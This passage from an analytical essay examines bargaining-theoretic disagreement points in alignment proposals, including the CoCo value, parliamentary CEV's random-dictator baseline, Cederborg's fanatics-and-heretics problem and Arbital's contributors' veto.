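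Treutlein doubts that such a threat should determine the disagreement point, because the second party must commit itself to an act it would regret, and because rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion. The need for commitment is a weaker objection when the parties expect to deal with each other for a long time. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games than in Nash's one-off setting.

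### A disagreement point that nobody would regret

Diffractor traces the problem to one of the conditions behind the CoCo value, which is that an extra option should never hurt a party. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because a sensible opponent will swerve. Installing a steering wheel gives that driver another option but makes the result worse for them, because the opponent can now demand that they take turns swerving. It may therefore be sensible to pay someone who can't help being dangerous, but it isn't sensible to pay someone who could easily do something else.

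Diffractor proposes using the strategies each party would want to play if talks had failed as the disagreement point. Each party's strategy must be its best response to the other's, ignoring any effect on the bargain. The parties then maximize their total payoff and split the gain over that point equally. If using the harmful option cost its owner even one dollar, the owner would not use it after talks failed. Both sides' fallback payoffs would then be zero, and the 500-dollar payment would disappear. Under the CoCo value, the one-dollar cost would reduce the payment by only 50 cents.

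Diffractor recommends a correlated equilibrium. The parties may coordinate through a shared random signal, as drivers do with traffic lights, and neither gains by ignoring it. Computers can find correlated equilibria efficiently, while ordinary equilibria can be very hard to compute.

Diffractor admits two unsolved problems. There are usually many correlated equilibria, and the proposal offers no principled way to choose among them. In the original $1,000 example, the owner doesn't care whether it uses the option, so using it and not using it are both best responses. The payment could be anything from $0 to $500, depending on which response the parties treat as their fallback.

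The other problem arises with more than two parties. The usual way to divide gains among many people, the Shapley value, depends on how much each possible coalition could gain. But that depends on what everyone outside the coalition does. Outsiders might unite against it, or each might act alone, and the proposal leaves open which to assume.

In an example from Treutlein, three parties acting separately get 5, 5 and 15. If all three cooperate, they could get 6, 6 and 17. But the first two could cooperate without the third, which would give them 8 each and leave the third with 5. No possible agreement gives the third party its 15 and the other two the 8 each they could get as a pair.

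As a remedy, Treutlein suggests lowering each party's disagreement payoff to the best it could do if the others made whatever deals suited them least conveniently for it, without making threats. In this example the third party's payoff falls from 15 to 5, and Nash's rule then gives the three parties 7, 7 and 11. The first two would still prefer to leave and get 8 each. Changing individual disagreement payoffs is therefore not enough, and the rule also needs a constraint for the pair, as in Ray and Vohra's approach. (Treutlein also points to Diffractor's later work on a more threat-resistant rule, the ROSE value, as worth investigating.)

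### The updateless reply

A commenter on Diffractor's post objected that the proposal evaluates threats at the wrong time. Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses a complete policy as if it had not yet learned which situation it would be in, and then follows that policy. A driver in chicken could adopt the policy of going straight whenever negotiations fail. If this makes the other driver agree to a deal, the first driver never has to carry out the threat. For such an agent, a fallback that looks irrational after negotiations fail may be a sensible choice beforehand, so the CoCo value need not depend on an absurd hypothetical.

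This is a good reply to the claim that nobody would carry out such threats, but the target can also choose its policy in advance. In the 1,000-dollar example, a target that faces a settled policy of threatening loses 500 by paying and 1,000 by refusing, so it should pay. If the target already has a settled policy of refusing, the owner of the option gains nothing by threatening and would do better not to if threats cost anything. Each side wants to settle its policy first so that the other must respond to it. Updateless reasoning makes both policies available but does not determine which comes first, so the parties are again in a game of chicken, this time over policies.

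The commenter also worried that Diffractor's rule would reward agents for changing their preferences before the bargain. A party that came to enjoy hurting others would really want to hurt them if negotiations broke down, so the rule would count its fallback. The commenter did not think this a very strong argument, because parties might also gain by misrepresenting their preferences under the existing rules. Still, the rule would not deal with the agents Yudkowsky worried about, whose harmful aims are genuine.

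Another suggestion in the same discussion was to base the disagreement point on what really happens when bargaining fails, so that any agreement would improve on a real alternative. But if the parties reach an agreement, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. The suggestion might work where negotiations sometimes fail and an observer can record the results, though it helps less with a bargain that happens only once.

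A rule that ignores threats is also hard to state, because a threat is only recognizable against some idea of what would normally happen. Treutlein notes that the difference between extortion and fair trade depends on the choice of default outcome. Anyone who wants to exclude threats from the disagreement point therefore has to first decide part of what that point should be.

### Simulated bargaining in AI research

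Current AI research on simulated bargaining rarely addresses these questions. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by having it negotiate with a copy of itself. The two copies took on opposing outlooks, such as cutting costs and maximizing quality, and discussed dilemmas like who should receive a hospital's last ventilator. They had up to seven turns each to agree on a plan. Another model scored the plan from 0 to 5 for how well it promoted "collective agency", a broad ideal that includes knowledge and concern for others. If the talks failed, the score was 0.

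The zero is a training penalty for the model and doesn't measure what either side would get without a deal. In the ventilator case, somebody still has to decide who receives the ventilator if the two sides disagree, and one side may be happy with that decision. The training makes the model better at resolving conflicts, but it penalizes every failure to agree, including one where a party would have been right to walk away.

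In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to choose the best compromise among health policies that affected three groups. In one case, the choice was between a policy that saved the groups $1, $101 and $101 per medical visit and a policy that saved each group $51. The first has the larger sum ($203 against $153), but the second has a much larger product. Participants strongly preferred the policies with the larger product. However, the study set every group's disagreement payoff at one, so no group had a better alternative to agreement than any other. The results therefore don't show whether people think a group that can leave should get more.

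Researchers who study commercial negotiation define the payoff from leaving more explicitly. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for AI negotiators, gives each party a payoff for walking away. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) likewise measures proposed divisions by the parties' gains over their disagreement points. A buyer's alternative is often easy to describe, such as a price from another seller. It is harder to decide what payoff to assign to a hospital patient or a moral outlook if a simulated discussion breaks down.

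*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* comes close to specifying a disagreement point. Its formula is a Nash product of each person's gain over a "non-cooperative baseline", and elsewhere it requires that everyone do better than their best outside option. But it never specifies the baseline, which could be the status quo, open conflict or a lottery over who decides everything, or discusses whether the outside option should be subtracted from each person's payoff or serve only as a floor. The prompts that tell language models to simulate a negotiation don't specify what happens if the talks fail.

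The accompanying experiment could not reveal this gap because it used only yes-or-no questions. In one of the stories used to develop the prompts, a stranger offers Hank a million dollars to replace a flower in an absent neighbour's garden with a plastic one. The researchers' correct answer is that Hank may do it, because a deal could benefit both him and his neighbour. On a later set of 240 cases involving AI agents, models that simulated a negotiation judged nearly all of them correctly.

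How Hank and the neighbour should share the million depends on whether the neighbour has a right to refuse. If the neighbour could stop the deal, both would get nothing without an agreement, and Nash's rule would give each of them about half the money. If Hank could go ahead anyway, he would have the million regardless, and the neighbour could expect little more than compensation for the flower. But the prompt tells the model to ignore "all prior assumptions about rights".

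## Parliamentary CEV and the random-dictator baseline

Unlike those prompts, the parliamentary version of CEV has a definite disagreement point. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate believing that if they reach no deal, a lottery will pick one of them to decide everything. This random-dictator baseline is meant to make large groups take small ones seriously. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg pointed out that it also rewards people who want the AI to hurt others, and that the reward grows with the harm they want.

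### A parliament of moral theories

The procedure began as advice for someone unsure which moral theory is right. Nick Bostrom suggested it in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion thread, reproduces Bostrom's short 2009 description. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone with 90% confidence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, which aims to maximize total happiness, might live mostly selfishly but give part of their income to research on preventing human extinction.

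Under ordinary majority voting, the egoists in that parliament would have no reason to give up anything. Bostrom therefore added "an extra trick". The delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so the egoists think they face a 10% chance of losing completely and will make concessions to reduce it. In fact the parliament adopts whichever option gets the most votes, so the person never has to act on a less popular option picked by chance.

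*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) developed the idea more fully, using the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 count only human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 also count the welfare of pigs but not of clams, and want the linguine. Ten count all animals and want the curry, and the last 20 object only to pork. The other 60 delegates all have a reason to bargain votes away from the pie, and the ten also have a reason to bargain votes away from the linguine. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, which few delegates want most but none strongly opposes.

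The delegates must falsely believe that a lottery decides the vote. Newberry and Ord point out that members of a real parliament would eventually notice that no lottery ever took place, but the designer of an imaginary parliament can stipulate that its delegates don't know.

### From theories to people

Arbital's page on CEV uses the parliament to settle disagreements among people. It gives the example of a vegan who fears that an AI acting for humanity would ignore animals. Most people would gain little from cruelty to animals, so a small group that strongly opposes it should be able to negotiate an end to it by trading away a modest share of the group's influence. The vegan therefore has no need to seize control of the AI.

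Cederborg assumes that the parliament holds a single vote, on what kind of successor AI to build. Separate votes can produce cycles of majority preferences. If three equal groups rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A single vote avoids these cycles, but it puts every issue into one negotiation, so a delegate with leverage can ask for anything.

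The delegates' ignorance is also harder to justify when they represent people instead of theories. Those people are supposed to know everything the AI knows, so the designer would have to make an exception and hide from the delegates that there is no lottery. If the delegates found out, a majority would no longer have a reason to compromise.

### Fallbacks for theories that cannot leave

A moral theory cannot leave a negotiation the way a region can leave a country. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, accept that bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They propose choosing whichever disagreement point leads to sensible advice. Their candidates are the "anti-utopia point" (the worst available outcome by each theory's standards), the random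 dictator, and something fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. In the 2014 thread, one commenter found the random dictator the natural choice. Another suggested the life of a typical person, who is kind to their family, gives to some good causes, tells white lies and cheats a little on their taxes.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version of Nash's rule that gives more weight to theories the person finds more plausible. With 99% confidence in one theory and 1% in another, it picks the option with the largest value of

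(u1 − d1)^0.99 × (u2 − d2)^0.01.

A bad enough fallback can cancel the protection that the weights give against the unlikely theory. Suppose there are two options, and each theory scores its own favourite 1 and the other's favourite 0. If the 1% theory scores failure to agree at 0 and the 99% theory scores it below −99, the rule picks the 1% theory's favourite outright. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that the likelier theory has a very weak bargaining position in such a case, and add that this explanation will not reassure anyone who finds the result fanatical.

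*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) leaves open whether bargaining or the standard approach is better. The standard approach scores each option by every moral theory, weights each score by confidence in that theory and adds them up. The paper's 2019 preprint tentatively ranked bargaining below it.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, take their disagreement point from markets. Each theory starts with a share of the person's resources equal to the person's confidence in it, and if there is no deal, each theory's representative spends that share as it likes. Suppose Jane is giving away her savings and divides her confidence equally between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is gravely wrong. Without a deal, half her money would pay for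 fertility treatment and half for contraception, and the two would cancel out. Both representatives would rather buy bed nets against malaria. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the two theories score the result as

10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

Both scores are 0 without a deal. If everything goes to bed nets, both are 3, and no other split gives a larger product.

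Some choices cannot be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine someone with 10% confidence that it would be right to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others. In the first version of their theory, each side gets lottery tickets in proportion to the person's confidence in it, so there is a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds this result plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their second version keeps the lottery in the negotiation but then takes the most likely option, which is essentially Bostrom's trick.

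### Fanatics and heretics

Cederborg asks what this trick would do in a parliament of people. A tiny group of fanatics considers everyone else a heretic and sincerely believes that heretics deserve the worst punishment possible. If a fanatic's delegate won the lottery, the AI would inflict that punishment. The fanatics would gladly trade this small chance for the certainty of a lesser punishment. Most heretics' delegates would agree, because a small chance of the worst punishment is worse for the people they represent than the certainty of the lesser one.

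In Cederborg's example of the lesser punishment, the AI creates 10^15 new minds for each heretic, designs them so that that heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10^15 subjective years. The delegates accept this as long as the AI can think of something far worse, which Cederborg considers very safe to assume.

The bargain is especially perverse because the heretics accept punishment to avoid a lottery that would never be held. If the talks failed, the parliament would adopt the option with the most votes, and the fanatics would lose unless the heretics scattered their votes very widely.

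In the 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky conceded the point and gave numbers. Suppose 1% of people would genuinely prefer to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the good outcome is good. For everyone else, the good outcome is worth 1, getting nothing is worth 0 and hell is worth −100. If the talks fail, they have a 99% chance of the good outcome and a 1% chance of hell, which is worth

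0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

Getting nothing is slightly better than that, so everyone else would accept it. The 1% could then "steal the entire future". Yudkowsky called this "more-than-sufficient reason" not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

The same calculation works for small groups and mild harms. If a fraction p of the group wants to do harm, everyone else's fallback drops to zero when the harm is (1 − p)/p times as bad as the good outcome is good. If p is 1%, the harm has to be 99 times as bad. A reviewer of Cederborg's post suggested imagining five people, one of them a sadist, who have to decide about cake and spanking. The sadist has a one in five chance of winning the lottery, so a spanking only has to be four times as bad as the cake is good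 to reduce the others' fallback to zero.

### How much the minority would get

Yudkowsky calculates the worst deal that everyone else would accept. Everyone else would get that deal if the 1% could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, as the majority can in Leventoglu and colleagues' model. Bostrom's parliament has no fixed rule for dividing the gains from a deal, so the delegates might do better or worse than this.

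Nash's rule gives much less alarming results. Suppose the two sides are dividing a future worth 1 in total, and the 1% would be almost as happy to control all of it as to create their hell. If each person has a delegate, the 99% have 99 times as much weight in the Nash product.

| How many times as bad the harm is as the good outcome is good | Everyone else's fallback | Everyone else's share under Nash's rule |
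|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.989 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 0.89 |
| 9,900 | −98.01 | 0 |

At Yudkowsky's figure of 100, everyone else keeps 98% of the future instead of losing it all. (They would keep 49% if each side sent only one delegate.) But every increase in the harm that the 1% want still transfers some of the future to them. Cederborg's central complaint in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) is that the more harm someone wants to inflict, the more they can ask for. A more moderate bargaining rule therefore helps only if there is a limit to how bad the harm can be.

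### Why a ban on threats would not help

Bostrom wanted to stipulate that delegates "should not engage in blackmail", although he had no full definition of blackmail. Such a ban might deal with strategic threats, but the fanatics' preferences are sincere. To work against them, the ban would have to stop delegates from doing their job, which is to represent their constituents honestly.

Newberry and Ord argue that the parliament resists fanaticism because a theory cannot gain influence just by treating everything as hugely important. Kaczmarek and colleagues make the same claim for Nash's rule, since it ignores the units in which each side keeps score. But in Cederborg's example, the fanatics' influence comes from how much the heretics would hate the punishment, not from the size of the fanatics' own scores, and the heretics have no way to hate it less.

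This also explains why few people noticed the problem while the parliament contained only moral theories. Two theories can be exact opposites, as Jane's are about births, but each loses about as much from the other's victory as it gains from its own. Cederborg's case requires what Yudkowsky calls negative skew, where hurting the other side is far easier than helping it. As Cederborg says, it would be surprising if someone had confidence in a moral theory that calls for hurting another of their theories, but among billions of people, some are certain to want to hurt others.

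### Dropping the lottery

Removing the lottery and letting the delegates negotiate under the real voting rule would avoid any trouble the lottery causes, but Cederborg objects in a 2025 essay that any solid majority could then do whatever it liked. If 51% of people agreed about everything and had even a mild preference for the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible, they would win every vote and the AI would do it. The same is true of any rule that satisfies the Condorcet criterion, which requires choosing an option that would beat every other in a one-to-one vote.

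Elections do not usually end this way, because persecuting half a country is difficult and may start a civil war. An AI powerful enough to prevent resistance would remove that deterrent. The lottery restores it, because the majority would face a 49% chance of losing everything. Cederborg thinks they would back down instantly.

Adding up people's utilities instead of bargaining has its own dangers. One method rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance, so that nobody gains influence by using bigger numbers. Cederborg's counterexample is Bob, who wants one outcome and regards all others as equally bad. If there are 10^22 possible outcomes, Bob's rescaled utility for his favourite is about 100 billion higher than for any other. For a person who likes half the outcomes and dislikes the rest, the gap is only 2, so Bob would outweigh 8 billion such people, whose combined opposition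 could total only 16 billion. The rules that Peitler and Schlag defend would not have this flaw, because they score everyone's best option as 1.

Cederborg presents a choice between a lottery and majority rule, but there are other possible disagreement points, including two of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's candidates. In the table, the numbers are Yudkowsky's and each person has one delegate.

| Disagreement point | Everyone else's fallback | Everyone else's share under Nash's rule |
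|---|---|---|
| The AI does nothing | 0 | 0.99 |
| Random dictator | −0.01 | 0.98 |
| Each side's worst outcome | −100 | 0 |

The third row is the case in which the 1% theory wins outright, but with people in place of theories. The first row looks like the best fix. If the AI does nothing when the talks fail, the fallback contains no harm, so nobody gains by wanting more harm. Yudkowsky rejects the random dictator in his note without choosing a replacement, and doing nothing fits Arbital's general instruction to leave contested matters alone.

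Kaczmarek and colleagues' fallback would do less well. If everyone could spend an equal share of the world's resources as they liked, the 1% could spend theirs on hurting the rest. If resources do 100 times as much harm in their hands as good in others', the fallback is again worth −0.01 to everyone else. Markets are safer only because the law restricts what owners can do to other people with their property.

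### Leaving nobody worse off

If the disagreement point is the AI doing nothing, Nash's rule lets every person on Earth veto any outcome they consider worse than that by their own standards. Another proposed repair has a similar effect. It keeps the lottery but lets delegates vote only for Pareto improvements, which make someone better off and nobody worse off. A fanatic who won the lottery could then choose among improvements but could not order a punishment.

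Cederborg replied in a 2025 essay that among billions of people there are no such changes, because any action by a powerful AI, and even its inaction, would be worse for someone. Suppose one man believes that an AI able to punish heretics has a duty to do so, and would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty. One of the heretics would rather have no AI than be punished. No AI can satisfy both, so the delegates would have no options, however clever the AI was.

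This is convincing if the man would not give up his principle for anything. But many resentful people would accept others' gains if they received enough themselves. Suppose ten people can share 40 units of a good. Nine care only about their own share. The tenth also wants the good, but loses one unit of satisfaction for each unit the others receive. If the nine get 2 units each and the tenth gets 22, he loses 18 units of satisfaction but is still 4 better off, so everyone has gained. The requirement can therefore protect everyone from harm and still reward resentment, in this case by giving the most spiteful person eleven times as much as anyone else.

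Whether a change is a Pareto improvement depends on what counts as being worse off. Economists who say that a policy hurts nobody usually mean that nobody loses income, health or freedom. They do not count a bigot's annoyance at other people's good fortune. On that narrower definition, an AI that cured diseases without anyone losing any of these things could well be a Pareto improvement. But somebody would have to decide in advance which preferences count, and CEV was meant to spare its designers such decisions as far as possible.

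### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg suggests an explicit rule for which preferences about a person the AI should count. The AI would ignore a preference about any individual, whom Cederborg calls Steve, unless it expressed concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI's taking it into account. The same rule would protect everyone, so nobody would need special treatment.

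The rule changes the fallback. A fanatic who won the lottery could still take all the resources, leaving the others with 0, but could not have them punished. With Yudkowsky's numbers, everyone else's fallback would rise from −0.01 to 0.99 and stay there regardless of how much harm the fanatics wanted. The rule acts like an individual right, which excludes certain outcomes before bargaining begins.

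Cederborg argues that an AI following this rule would no longer be doing what a group wants. The 2025 essay gives the example of Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he stops liking it. They all feel equally strongly, they disagree about nothing else, and nobody has views about personal autonomy. An AI that carries out the group's wishes has to change Dave, while one that gives him a say over preferences about him has to leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that the rule departs from CEV, but argues that Steve should oppose any design without something like it, since he would have no influence over a very powerful AI's goals for him.

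It is hard to tell which preferences are about Steve. A wish to see him suffer clearly is, but a wish for a quiet neighbourhood also affects him if he plays the drums. A wish to imprison a murderer is about the murderer, who may well disapprove, so the AI might have to ignore it unless it could treat this as concern for other people's safety. Unless extrapolation had corrected the belief behind it, the exception for well-being would let through a wish to punish heretics in order to save their souls, because that wish expresses concern for them.

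The rule also gives no say to the new minds in Cederborg's example, because they are not among the people whose volitions the AI extrapolates. If a fanatic wants them to suffer because Steve would hate it, the AI ignores the preference because it is about Steve, but nothing in the rule prevents their suffering if the fanatic wants it for its own sake. Cederborg describes the kind of influence this rule gives people as necessary but not sufficient for a safe design.

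### Would extrapolation remove the hatred?

Defenders of CEV can reply that the parliament would never contain these fanatics, because its delegates represent extrapolated volitions. A lot of hatred, like the wish for revenge in Arbital's example, depends on mistakes that extrapolation would correct. Someone who wants heretics to burn because a god commands it might stop wanting it after learning that there is no such god.

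Cederborg's thought experiment assumes that each delegate represents a person perfectly, so it shows what the parliament would do with hateful preferences but not how many of them would survive extrapolation. Some probably would. New facts can undermine a belief that heretics are dangerous, but they may not change a basic conviction that certain people deserve to suffer. A designer could adjust the extrapolation until such convictions disappeared, but it would then no longer show what those people would want. The contributors' veto that Yudkowsky proposed for other reasons might block a terrible result, but it would not correct the procedure that produced it.

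The worse the possible harm, the more fanatics' minds extrapolation has to change. If it changed the minds of 99 in every 100, Yudkowsky's 1% would shrink to one person in 10,000. If hell were 100 times as bad as the good outcome is good, everyone else's fallback would then recover to about 0.99, but if hell were 10,000 times as bad, the fallback would drop below zero again. If only one fanatic remained among 8 billion people, hell would have to be about 8 billion times as bad to push the fallback below zero.

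That sounds absurdly large, but Cederborg's lesser punishment adds up to 10^30 years of torment for each heretic. If a heretic's concern keeps growing in proportion to the suffering, one fanatic is enough. If instead there is a limit to how much worse any outcome can seem to a person, even one who knows everything the AI knows, then a small enough group of fanatics would have little bargaining leverage.

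## The contributors' veto in Yudkowsky's CEV proposal

Cederborg's fanatics are a tiny minority, but Yudkowsky also considers, on Arbital, a majority whose extrapolated wishes would horrify the people who built the AI. He proposes letting the builders' own extrapolated volitions reject the result. This amounts to an exit right for a single group. To stop the builders from using it as leverage, the AI would delete certain thoughts from the extrapolated people.

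### A selfish majority

In Arbital's scenario, 90% of people are selfish even after a sound extrapolation. They want rights for themselves and the freedom to create artificial people and hurt them. The builders object, but a parliament would not help them. The artificial people don't exist yet, so they have no delegates, and the 90% would enjoy ruling like gods enough to outweigh even a strong minority vote.

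People disagree about how likely this is. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 essay, argues that even a brutal dictator's extrapolated wishes would probably produce a flourishing world, since much of the brutality comes from the need to stay in power. It adds that a mind designed only for a task would probably be unable to suffer. One commenter replied that some people enjoy cruelty and would want the suffering itself, and said that Putin controlling such an AI would be worse than human extinction.

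In 2004 Yudkowsky called a similar case, with 80% of people selfish, "a real possibility", and relied on the programmers' power to abandon the project. They could delegate that decision to a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would approve or reject the predicted outcome. But a present-day judge might reject a good future out of culture shock. Yudkowsky imagined American abolitionists of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, recoiling from interracial marriage and wondering whether abolition had been a good idea. Arbital's later procedure gives the decision to extrapolated contributors, who know what the AI knows. Culture shock is less of a problem for them, but their veto helps only if they turn out to be less selfish than everyone else.

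### The procedure

1. The AI extrapolates everyone alive and works out what they would have it do. Arbital calls this the Everyone-CEV.
2. The AI extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project, giving more weight to those who contributed more. This Contributor-CEV votes yes or no on the Everyone-CEV. If it votes yes, the AI goes ahead.
3. If it votes no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people that, given unchecked power, would neither consult other people's volitions nor care about their welfare. The result is the Fallback-CEV.
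4. The Contributor-CEV votes on the Fallback-CEV. If it votes yes, the AI goes ahead.
5. If it votes no again, the AI shuts down safely, and the builders rethink or follow a plan they had already agreed on.

Arbital suggests measuring contributions by some mix of what people achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did relative to what they could have done. Counting achievements favours an investor who gave 1% of a fortune over a clerk who gave most of a small salary, and counting effort does the reverse. In Arbital's story, Fred funds the project, Grace works on it, and Evelyn decides not to oppose it. If Evelyn counts as a contributor, so might anyone who could have sabotaged the project and didn't.

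The contributors may also disagree, and Arbital does not specify how to reach a single verdict when they do. If a split counts as a no, the most easily horrified contributors have the most power. If the contributors bargain over the verdict, they need a disagreement point of their own.

Arbital describes the Fallback-CEV as a kind of poetic justice. If acting unilaterally is acceptable, selfish people have no grounds for complaint when the builders unilaterally exclude their selfish parts. But the filter may fail to exclude some of the people it is meant to exclude. Someone might consult every human being's wishes and look after them all, yet see nothing wrong with enslaving artificial minds. Unless caring for others includes caring for beings who don't exist yet, that person would pass, and the Fallback-CEV could permit such slavery.

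### How an unused veto could change the result

If the contributors reject a plan, it ends for everybody, whereas a country can usually carry on after a region secedes. The contributors' position resembles that of the regulator in Kohlberg and Neyman's example, whose approval everyone else needed.

The extrapolated people would know about the veto, so a majority that expected a rejection could change its plan to avoid one. Arbital calls this a "UDT influence", after updateless decision theory, because the contributors' policy would affect the result before they voted.

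Suppose the contributors score outcomes from 0 to 100 and can tolerate anything that scores at least 20. They would score the Fallback-CEV at 60, since it leaves out the majority's most selfish parts. Left alone, the majority would choose an outcome that the contributors score at 30. They could tolerate that, but if they think strategically, they will reject it to get 60. If the majority foresees this and would rather compromise than have the AI exclude part of it, it will offer them an outcome they score at 60, doubling their score without their having to reject anything.

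The AI therefore extrapolates people without any worries they would have about the veto. It also removes from the contributors any strategic thought that a rejection would lead to something better, whether the Fallback-CEV or a redesign after a shutdown. The contributors judge only whether the plan is too horrible to allow. The table shows how they would score the final result in the example, and in a harsher one where the majority's own choice scores only 10.

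| What the AI deletes | Majority's own choice scores 30 | Majority's own choice scores 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 60 |
| Only the worry about the veto | 60, after a veto | 60, after a veto |
| Only the contributors' strategy | 30 | 20 |
| Both | 30 | 60, after a veto |

Removing the contributors' strategy accounts for most of the reduction in leverage. That change alone turns the veto into a floor at 20, which doesn't affect a majority that would have chosen 30 anyway.

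Deleting the worry serves a different purpose, as it gets the majority to ask for what it really wants, which the contributors can then judge. Otherwise, a majority that wanted the 10 would aim for the worst outcome the contributors could stand.

The drawback is that the veto no longer deters anyone. If the stronger state in Leventoglu and colleagues' federation could not foresee a departure, it would never improve its offer, and the weaker one would leave. Similarly, the majority in the harsher example would have accepted an outcome that scored 20, but never learns that it needs to. If the contributors then reject the Fallback-CEV too, the AI shuts down, even though both sides might have preferred the compromise.

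### Can strategy be separated from values?

In the simplest case, the AI only has to work out whether a person who opposes a plan would support it if there were no veto. If so, the person is opposing it strategically, and the AI can extrapolate them as if there were no veto, much as the parliament's designer hides from the delegates that there is no lottery.

Other cases are harder. Suppose a woman would like to own artificial servants but gives up the idea because it appals many people and she wants to live on good terms with them. Her motive is consideration for others, but it could look like worry about a veto. If the AI deletes that motive, she will seem more selfish than she is, and the contributors will be more likely to reject a plan that she and people like her would have moderated. Someone else may object on principle to a few people holding a veto. If the AI deletes that objection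 too, humanity's extrapolated volitions can't decide to abolish the veto, though CEV should let them replace any part of the arrangement.

Some values may have begun as strategies. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that trace some human values to natural selection. Resentment of unfair treatment is a plausible example, because people who reliably refuse bad offers tend to get better ones. A contributor who finds an unequal future intolerable may feel this sincerely, without considering what rejecting it would bring. Deleting the resentment would change what the contributor values, but keeping it would preserve a disposition that works like a commitment to refuse.

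Sincere standards can therefore still give the contributors an advantage. In the example where the majority would choose 30, contributors who can tolerate anything above 20 get 30. If they could tolerate nothing below 31, they would reject the plan and get 60. Someone who understood this could recruit easily horrified contributors before the launch, and the AI would find no strategic thoughts in them to delete.

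The meaning of "too horrible" is also unclear once the contributors stop comparing alternatives. A utility function shows which outcomes a person prefers and by how much, but it has no built-in point below which an outcome becomes intolerable. Elsewhere Arbital suggests asking whether the contributors would regret having built the AI, but the answer depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a reckless rival would have built a worse AI, they might not regret even a dreadful result. The deletion, as Arbital words it, removes the contributors' thought that rejection would lead to something better, but it may leave their fear that rejection would lead to something worse.

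### Voting yes or no

In Arbital's version of CEV, the contributors can vote on the plan but cannot make a "detailed correction" to it. This follows Yudkowsky's 2004 rule that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not". If the contributors could amend a plan that scored 30, they could raise it to 100 by giving themselves everything they wanted. Because they can only accept or reject the plan, their score is either 30 or whatever the Fallback-CEV would score.

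Yudkowsky also said the programmers should have about three tries at a design, which would give them 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). He thought they should be very reluctant to look through sixteen designs, which would be 4 bits, and that searching for one that especially suited them would be gerrymandering. The contributors' procedure has three possible endings, so it also gives the contributors at most 1.6 bits.

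Bits measure how many options someone can choose among, but not how much the choice matters. The choice between permitting and preventing slavery, for example, is a single bit.

The first no vote moves power from humanity as a whole to the parts of it that the contributors are likely to find more congenial, without switching anything off. This gives the contributors a limited way to steer the outcome, which would tempt them to vote strategically.

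A shutdown could also let the contributors start again. People who can reject plans until they see one they like have almost as much power as people who can write the plan. Arbital warns that if a project needed a dozen tries, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden, but the procedure sets no limit on redesigns after a shutdown.

Cederborg argues in *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI* that adding a Last Judge does not make it less urgent to work out what an AI should aim at. The same is true of the contributors' vote. It can block a bad plan, but somebody still has to find a good one, and a rushed project might leave the vote out.

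### Why only the contributors?

Arbital defends the veto on the principle that "our own power may not be used against us", so fairness does not oblige the builders to run an AI they would regret having made. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that a refusal before launch leaves humanity no worse off than before. This is a good argument against forcing people to finish a project they find abhorrent. It is less convincing to someone with a fatal disease that the Everyone-CEV would have cured, or to people who bore the project's risks without a say in it.

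The contributors' veto covers every subject but belongs to only a few people, so outsiders who find the result intolerable can't veto it. Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes a rule that would give everyone a say, but only over hostile preferences about themselves. If everyone had a veto over the whole plan, probably no plan would pass. A randomly chosen jury would be fairer, but in Arbital's scenario about 90% of the jurors would want the slavery, so the veto can protect the builders' values only if people who share those values hold it.

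*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* recommends asking of any design what type of person would gain disproportionate influence. Under the contributors' veto, it would be a large contributor who finds many things intolerable. If a company built the AI, that could be a wealthy investor. Such influence is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's principle that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, even though the AI weights everybody equally when it works out the Everyone-CEV.

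### The power to withdraw support

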